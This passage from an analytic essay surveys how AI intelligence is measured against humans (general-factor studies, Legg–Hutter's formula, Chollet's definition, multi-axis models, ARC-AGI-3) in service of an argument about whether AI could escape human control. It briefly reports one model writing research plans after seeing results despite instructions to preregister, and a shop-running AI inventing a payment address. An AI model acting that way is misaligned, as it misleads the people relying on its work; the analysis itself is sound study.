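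Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott write in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that a full system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". Taken literally, that means using the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide the large practical difference between them, so the lowest score isn't enough on its own either. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile of scores alongside the total, because an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

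AI systems can partly work around such gaps. A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and regard them as brittle, since rereading uses a lot of computation and fails when a job takes days or weeks. Giving workarounds less credit makes sense when measuring similarity to human cognition, but their performance is what matters for predicting who would prevail in a struggle over control.

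*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists settled on the fixed list's ten-part structure before anyone saw how AI systems would score, so a developer can't pass its system by picking the tests that suit it. But it also finds that the definition excludes autonomous agency. An AI could therefore reach 100 without being able to pursue a goal unaided, which is a problem for the control argument because that argument is about beings that act on goals.

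Tests made for people may also measure something else when a machine takes them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each family. It cites a comparison that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour on matching tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence against ability tests, because attitude questionnaires are easier to answer misleadingly than mathematics problems, but it shows that the link between a score and behaviour needs checking.

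GPT-5 is now an old model, and no newer model seems to have an official score. In August 2026 the definition's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present their results, listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in this forecast.

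The lack of newer scores left people to argue about AGI without a common measure. On 6 September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the definition, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, analysts at the consulting firm Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion, but used their own criteria of learning new skills, collaborating and building tools while pursuing goals across domains. They also complained that Marcus had switched to a different list of ten requirements, some of them closer to superintelligence. Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on which of these lists one uses.

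### A score for every possible agent

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to derive weights from a principle instead of choosing them by judgment. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that selects the next action given everything that has happened so far.
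- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward stays between 0 and 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
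- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Since Υ is a single number, it puts any two agents on one scale, however uneven their abilities.

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a mathematics game and a planning game, and the AI again scores 0.9 and 0.2 while the person scores 0.5 on both. On one reference machine, the program for the mathematics game is 3 bits long and the one for the planning game is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The AI's weighted total is about 0.119 and the person's is 0.078. On another machine the lengths are swapped, so the AI's total falls to about 0.053 while the person's stays at 0.078, and the person scores higher.

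The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight. Mathematicians often treat this choice as harmless because one universal computer can imitate another using a fixed interpreter program, so program lengths on the two machines differ by no more than the interpreter's length. But the weights depend exponentially on program length. An interpreter of 100 bits, about as much data as a dozen typed characters, can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or roughly a million trillion trillion.

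Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, someone can choose a reference machine on which that agent scores as close to the maximum as they like. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The proof shows that the mathematics alone can't rule out such contrived machines. But nobody would choose one in good faith, so reasonable choices might still agree about some pairs of agents.

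Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent dominates another. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, someone can construct an environment that leads to that situation and rewards only the second agent's action, so the first agent loses there however clever it is. Comparing agents across every environment therefore can't rank them unless the environments are weighted. Good can speak of surpassing people, and Bostrom of nearly dominating them, only because they restrict the comparison, Good to intellectual activities and Bostrom to the vaguely defined "domains of interest."

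*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, uses the measure as a background idea and doesn't apply it literally. They say that, given ideal algorithms, the score can rise smoothly as computing power grows, while an actual system's abilities stay jagged compared with the human level. The two are compatible because a sum can rise steadily even when its parts rise unevenly. A smooth curve for Υ would not show when AI will pass people at planning, or whether that will happen before it passes them at persuasion.

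Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a person or an AI model, because there is no general way to compute the shortest program for an environment. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may cause problems in practice, not just in theory. Legg and Hutter have shown that a single scale for all agents can be defined, but this doesn't establish whether a jagged AI ranks above humans on it.

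### Learning quickly instead of knowing a lot

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled at a game by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from that experience. If two pupils start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition.

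Measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns would change the meaning of a jagged profile. An AI might write better code than history essays only because it had practised coding more, so uneven skills would not necessarily mean uneven intelligence. But a system can also learn some kinds of task faster than others, and then an average over tasks again depends on how much weight each one gets. Chollet's formula includes a value for each task, which someone has to choose.

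ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, puts part of this idea into practice. The system has to work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra needed fewer interactions than the human baseline to carry out a solution on the levels it completed. Forrester puts Astra's overall score at 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's software around the model, and at 99.9 percent with memory features from OpenAI.

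On this test an AI seems to learn at least as efficiently as people, which was far from true six months earlier. But that isn't yet a high score on Chollet's full definition, which discounts prior knowledge and experience. The test counts only actions inside a game, not the vast amount of text and practice that went into training the model. Human experience would also be hard to discount fairly, since a player brings years of childhood and millions of years of evolution to the game. Forrester's analysts point out that Astra, unlike a person, loses what it learns during a run when the run ends.

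### Whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks that most of these definitions begin with a mistake. In December 2025 he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people consider themselves general only because they don't notice what they can't do. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, is chess. He says people are terrible at it because they have too little memory to search through many possible moves.

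Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models both come close to being such systems. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

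LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which separates universal from general intelligence, as Hassabis asked. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. General intelligence, in what they take to be Hassabis's sense, is the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say that humans have neither, because even if a brain resembles a universal computer, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

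Hassabis and LeCun each have a point, but about different questions. Hassabis is talking about what a mind could learn if its limits were removed, and LeCun about what it can learn with them in place. People do have those limits, so LeCun's question is more useful for comparing real minds. Even if Hassabis is right, his sense of generality does little to support the control argument, because if brains and AI models are both general in principle, that can't make either more intelligent than the other.

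LeCun's observation doesn't undermine the control argument, though. Goldfeder and colleagues maintain that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer program plays far better. That is true, but we can still rank the program above Carlsen. They also call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because human cognition isn't general. If they are right, the word "general" is badly chosen, but the control argument still compares AI with people, whether or not either is general in an absolute sense.

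They argue, against Legg and Hutter, that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. This is a reason for engineers not to make top performance on the Legg–Hutter measure their goal. It is a weaker objection to using the measure as a scale, because the measure could rank two mediocre agents even if no agent ever came near the top.

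In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. The first part of the definition again requires dominance, but in what the AI can learn instead of what it can do today. A system could therefore have very uneven abilities at a given time and still qualify, as long as it could close each gap when a task required it. The second part depends on what counts as useful, which they deliberately leave open, suggesting economic value or social agreement as possible criteria.

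They also expect the strongest systems to be specialists, writing that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. If AI develops that way, there may be no single machine that premise 1 describes. In the same podcast, LeCun gave a separate reason for rejecting Hinton's conclusion, which is that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a scale and an AI ranked highest on it.

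## What test scores show about a single scale

Test scores can show whether people or AI models that do well at one kind of task also do well at others. If they do, a single number can summarize their abilities without losing much. Psychologists have collected such scores from people for more than a century, and researchers now do the same with AI models. A single scale describes AI models fairly well, but it works much less well for people and AI models together.

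### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists measure this link with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear connection, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation among people is about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman explained the positive correlations by a single underlying ability. Psychologists call the statistical component that the scores share g, or the general factor.

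Principal component analysis is a simple way to find a single scale in test scores. The analyst first rescales every test to have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, of 1. The analyst then chooses a weight for each test, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum of the scores varies as much as possible between test-takers. That sum is the first component. Its variance divided by the number of tests is the share of the total variation it captures. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

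If there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/k. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 give 55 percent. Having few tests inflates the share, since four uncorrelated tests still give 25 percent, while forty give 2.5 percent. Factor analysis, a related method, differs mainly in excluding variance specific to a single test.

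The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The factor doesn't depend much on which tests psychologists choose. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The factor also predicts school results, job performance and health.

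None of this establishes that g is an ability. It could be a real attribute that causes good scores, or it could result from the scores, as a pupil's average mark results from individual marks. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a theory of the second kind, which goes back to work by Thomson in 1916. In this theory, every mental test draws on many basic processes, and any two tests share some of them.

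Test scores can correlate even if nobody has a general ability. Suppose that people have 100 mental processes, that strength in one doesn't predict strength in another, and that each test draws equally on 50 processes picked at random. Two tests then share 25 processes on average, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find. Across twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 54 percent of the variance.

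The cause of g may not matter much for ranking people, because a higher score predicts better performance elsewhere either way. It matters more for machines. If g is one ability, a machine with a lot of it should do well at everything, but if g is a bundle of processes that people happen to share, a machine could have only some of them.

### A shared factor among AI models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for a general factor among AI models. The study started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66 percent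 of the variance.

That is a stronger factor than the human one, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Machines don't get tired, so they can take tests with thousands of questions, which leaves very little noise and raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests produces a stronger common factor. Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower ones, but they had to drop that structure because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fit acceptably. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

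Other samples give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks (standard AI tests). In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and also found a strong general factor, which rose with model size, along with a narrower factor for each benchmark.

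Hardy and colleagues' results also show how coarse such a ranking is. They compared the published ranking with one based on the general factor, after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how its developers had tuned it. About 90 percent of the models in the top 10 percent stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models (its method note counts 15). The median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

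This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one number. When the same models take two benchmarks, their scores are evidence of which one is harder, and a chain of such comparisons puts all the benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. A model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, which is useful because developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model gets nearly full marks.

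Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component captured about half the variance in the data behind an earlier version of the index, so a single number left out the other half. That share is lower than the 66 and 75 percent above, partly because this data covers more benchmarks, and more varied ones. All the benchmarks had positive weights, so improving on any of them raised a model's score on the component.

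The second component had high weights for tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or builds a factory in a game. It had negative weights for understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only just distinguishable from noise, and missing scores had to be filled in using those of similar models.

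The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on coding and computer work did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

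The control argument is stronger if a single ability underlies all the others. In that case, the progress in knowledge and mathematics that Hinton points to is a good sign that planning and persuasion will improve too. If there is no such ability, planning and persuasion will improve only when someone trains for them. Companies have commercial reasons to do so, but that is a separate argument about what developers will choose to build.

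### Old models and new models in one pool

Pooling models of different ages makes scores on different tests correlate more strongly. Suppose three old models score 10, 20 and 30 on test A and 30, 20 and 10 on test B. Three newer models score 70, 80 and 90 on A and 90, 80 and 70 on B. Within each generation, the models that score higher on A score lower on B, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.86, mostly because the newer models score higher on both tests.

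Epoch AI warns about this in its own data. METR has measured time horizons for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test will put models that far apart in the same order.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tried to separate out the effect of time in an April 2026 analysis of 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The analysis covered 14 benchmarks, but only 42 percent of the possible scores existed. For the 19 models that had taken all five central benchmarks, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77 percent, so time had inflated the shared factor but did not fully explain it.

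He also split the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to developers no longer following the same approach. Until early 2024, they mostly trained larger models on more data. Later, some of them trained models to reason at length before answering, or gave them tools.

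The last figure, 64 percent, is weak evidence because it rests on four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random to see what chance would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffled set in twenty still gave a first component of 64 percent or more, and with only four models such high shares should be more common. The 64 percent is therefore consistent with a weak general factor, a strong one or none. The evidence for a decline is better on the five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. That is still a small sample, and a second component did not stand out from chance in any of the groups he tested.

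He draws a bolder conclusion from what remains after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He infers that beneath the general factor, gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But this average mostly follows from the arithmetic. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component removes each model's overall level, so a model that is above its own level on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the leftover variances are similar, the average correlation will be about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positive may be more informative, and they include competition mathematics with expert science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

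### Why a scale for AI models may not have a place for people

Even a perfect scale for AI models could fail to place a person. Suppose three AI systems score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in planning. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so the first principal component explains all the variance, and each system outscores the one before it on both tests. A person who scores 50 on both tests is worse than all three systems at mathematics but better at planning, and so is incomparable with all of them.

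A general factor describes differences within a group. Researchers have found one within dogs, orangutans, deer and people, each tested as a separate group, but these findings don't show whether a clever dog is more intelligent than a clever deer. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the group's average on each test, which removes any weakness that all the members share. The ADeLe Team, which has developed another way to score AI, likewise points out that if most models of a generation have an ability, or most lack it, that ability doesn't explain the differences between them and the analysis won't find it.

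People can be placed on the AI scale only if roughly the same tasks are hard for both people and AI models. Haznitrama and colleagues checked this by giving versions of three psychological tests to ten AI models and to small groups of people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer hold one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so memory was their main limit. The AI models always had the complete record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received text as well as pictures, although the text added no new information about the game.

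They then measured whether each model found the same conditions hard as people did. For eight of the ten models, the rank correlation with people was near zero or negative, so these models did relatively better where people struggled. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as the typical agreement between two people. These figures are rough because there were so few participants. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models in the test, which suggests that the mismatch isn't a permanent feature of AI, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

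### A model with people and AI on four axes

In September 2026 a group of modellers published a statistical model that treats people as test-takers alongside AI systems. Its nine human tiers include average people, skilled generalists, experts in a field and committees of experts, plus two tiers of high-school students. The modellers had earlier tried putting people on a version of the single Epoch index, and to make this work they left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

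A single index predicts that a test-taker with a higher index will do at least as well on every benchmark as one with a lower index, and it treats exceptions as noise. Comparisons between people and AI have too many exceptions to dismiss this way. Skilled generalists solve about 98 percent of one set of abstract puzzles but get 22 percent on a multiple-choice test of expert science, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models show the reverse pattern, and a single index can't predict both.

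The new model therefore gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and predicts the score on a benchmark as follows:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

- c is the score from pure guessing, for example 0.25 when there are four options.
- a₁ to a₄ say how much the benchmark draws on each ability, and none of them is negative.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is 0.

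The modellers estimated all the quantities together, without deciding in advance what the abilities were, and named each axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Where the best AI systems stood in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people and level with skilled generalists, but below experts |
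| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Expert questions in biology and chemistry, research-level mathematics | Above all nine human tiers |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | Just reaching skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Tests of common sense and reading | Unclear, because no leading model has taken the main ones |

The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a one-axis model did. In the four-axis model, the best systems are ahead of the average person on the three axes with recent data. Compared with an expert, they are ahead on one of those axes and behind on the other two. The claim that they are "more intelligent than humans" would be nearly true if "humans" means the average person, but neither clearly true nor clearly false if it means an expert.

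The placements are less solid than they look in the table. As the modellers acknowledge, first place on the science axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Even a PhD chemist gets only 43 percent on one of the chemistry tests, which covers far more of the field than one person knows.

Missing data is a bigger problem. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many different sets of abilities fit equally well. When the modellers first ran their program several times, different runs produced different axes.

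They got one set of axes by adding two assumptions. The first favors fits in which each new model in a product line is better than the one before, although the data can override this. The second strictly requires an expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. This imposes dominance on much of the human side before the program uses any scores. That is a reasonable guess about averages, but it prevents the fit from showing a tier of experts who are worse than generalists at abstract puzzles, so people may look less jagged than they are.

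Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs put the human tiers in different places from the other six. In those four, the best AI systems are still below average people on fluid intelligence but are about to pass every human tier on agentic capabilities, including committees of experts. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well. They differ most on agentic capabilities, where only a handful of human measurements exist. Of the four axes, that one is closest to the abilities an AI would need to escape human control.

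The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, because it adds up the weighted abilities. The modellers tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, which is closer to the idea that a plan fails at its weakest step, but the fitting program did not converge. The data therefore gives little guidance on whether an AI's great knowledge could make up for poor planning.

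### Scoring many abilities separately

Another drawback of estimating abilities from the scores of a changing collection of models is that a model's result can shift when other models join. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from the tasks instead. Its designers chose its 18 dimensions in advance from research on human and machine cognition. The dimensions include attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of several fields.

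For each dimension, a written guide describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Level 3 in spatial reasoning, for instance, involves predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind. An AI rater applied the guides to about 16,000 benchmark questions, and the designers checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. This definition doesn't depend on other models, so a score stays the same when new models appear, and in principle a person can be scored on the same dimensions.

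The ADeLe Team tested whether these profiles predict how models perform on kinds of task the team had held back. They paired questions that a model had answered correctly with questions it had answered wrongly. Depending on the model, their method gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success in 73 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single overall score, without a measure of each question's difficulty, would give both questions the same chance.

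They go too far in one criticism of the general factor. They say it is inconsistent to accept both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. But jaggedness is a comparison with people, and the three imaginary systems above are all jagged even though they differ from one another along one line. Their objection to how researchers obtain the factors is stronger. Different teams have found one, two and three factors among language models, as one would expect if the number depends on the models and benchmarks they happened to collect.

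So far, little human data is available to compare with these profiles. One analysis used results from 183 questions in an international school test to place 13- and 14-year-olds on the same dimensions. It found that, wherever a comparison was possible, AI models passed pupils at about the top-fifth level during 2023 and 2024. This provides little evidence about how the models compare with adults or experts.

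The method can also make an uneven ability profile look flatter than it is. It estimates each ability only from questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. For example, a system at level 6 in mathematics and level 1 in natural science will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science. It will fail because of the science, but the method will count the failure against its mathematics.

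ADeLe's first version has no questions above level 5, so its estimates for the strongest models are extrapolations. All its questions are in text, and the models answer without tools. One dimension covers how long a task would take a competent person, but none covers carrying out a task on a computer and dealing with what goes wrong.

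## How uneven AI abilities are now, and whether that will last

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their colleagues coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in a 2023 field experiment on consultants who used AI. Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for how AI did some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, in ways that didn't match people's sense of which tasks were hard. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined "jagged intelligence". Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Karpathy's contrast between AI and the human brain, where knowledge and problem-solving skills are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

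The general factor in human test scores fits Karpathy's remark about people, but his remark about AI needs constant rechecking because models change so quickly that many examples from 2024 no longer hold.

### The strongest systems in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new top model: Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. These companies' best results go beyond what experts had managed. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the AI blogger thezvi, relays Anthropic's claim that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gives only to approved security customers, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

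In both cases the human baseline is high, because it consists of the specialists who had missed the same answers. But the test conditions favour the machine, because the reports leave out failed attempts and the companies chose which successes to announce.

Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on messier work before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, he calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He asked it to find an unsolved question about entrepreneurship and write a paper on it. The paper estimated that company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17 percent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD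 students, and it had taken him less than an hour.

But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and cut nothing. The model had also written some of its research plans after seeing earlier results, although he had asked it to register its methods in advance. When he asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint but did not find any of them on its own.

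An ordinary person could not have written the paper, but most people would have seen that it was too long. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes a similar split in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. These are the impressions of two experienced users, and neither measured how ordinary people would do on the same jobs. The evidence for AI's remaining weaknesses is therefore less solid than the evidence for its strengths, partly because taste is harder to grade than a proof.

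Older failures were much cruder. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It made up a payment address for customers, sold metal cubes at a loss and told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. A later model, Fable 5.2, wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if his MBA students had written it. He stopped the experiment before any customer could pay, so nobody learned whether the model would have run the business better than its predecessor ran the shop.

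### Surprising errors within one subject

People use "jagged" for two patterns with different consequences. An AI may be strong in one subject and weak in another, like the imaginary system that scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in planning. It may also fail an easy problem in a subject where it solves much harder ones. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses mainly on the second pattern. She points out that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but often doesn't in AI systems.

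Her clearest example is a school math problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to a set of school math problems in 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse. It is hard to imagine a mathematics olympiad medallist being misled by such details.

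An AI system can also score well for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because the photographs of malignant lesions in its training data more often included a ruler. It would presumably have failed on a malignant lesion photographed without one.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trains a language model on the puzzle in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He writes each scrambled board and the moves that solve it as one string of symbols, and trains the model to predict the next symbol without telling it the rules. Predicting the next symbol well amounts to choosing a good move, so a model trained this way can appear to understand the puzzle when it has only learned what solutions usually look like.

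These errors mean that even a single entry in a capability profile can mislead. A pupil who scores 90 in mathematics has probably missed the hardest questions, while an AI with the same score may have missed a mix of easy and hard ones. According to OpenAI's figure, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 91 percent, because 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.62. So one system could score 91 for accuracy and 62.5 for reliability on the same questions.

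Supervisors can plan around a subject in which an AI is known to be weak, but scattered errors are much harder to plan around. As the economist Joshua Gans told Metz, "we don't always know where the gaps are". People who hope to stay in charge because of an AI's weaknesses need to know what those weaknesses are, and need them to last.

### How one gap closed

The best-documented case of an AI weakness disappearing is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from ARC Prize. In each game, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize, people can solve every game, though this doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. The designers included a game if at least two of its ten human testers completed every level.

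The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the test was scored at its launch in March 2026. For each level, the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players is divided by the number the AI needed, and the result is squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25 percent, and one that needs fewer gets no bonus. Since the time a model spends thinking between actions doesn't count, the test measures how much a player learns from each action, and a low score can mean slow learning as well as outright failure.

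The best model in March scored about 0.5 percent on the test. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. Alberto found 7.8 percent scandalously good for a model but scandalously bad for a person, given that GPT-5.6 Sol had made progress on open problems in mathematics. He also guessed that AI would saturate the test by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

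On the same day, ARC Prize also gave Astra a score of 99.9 percent. The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it.

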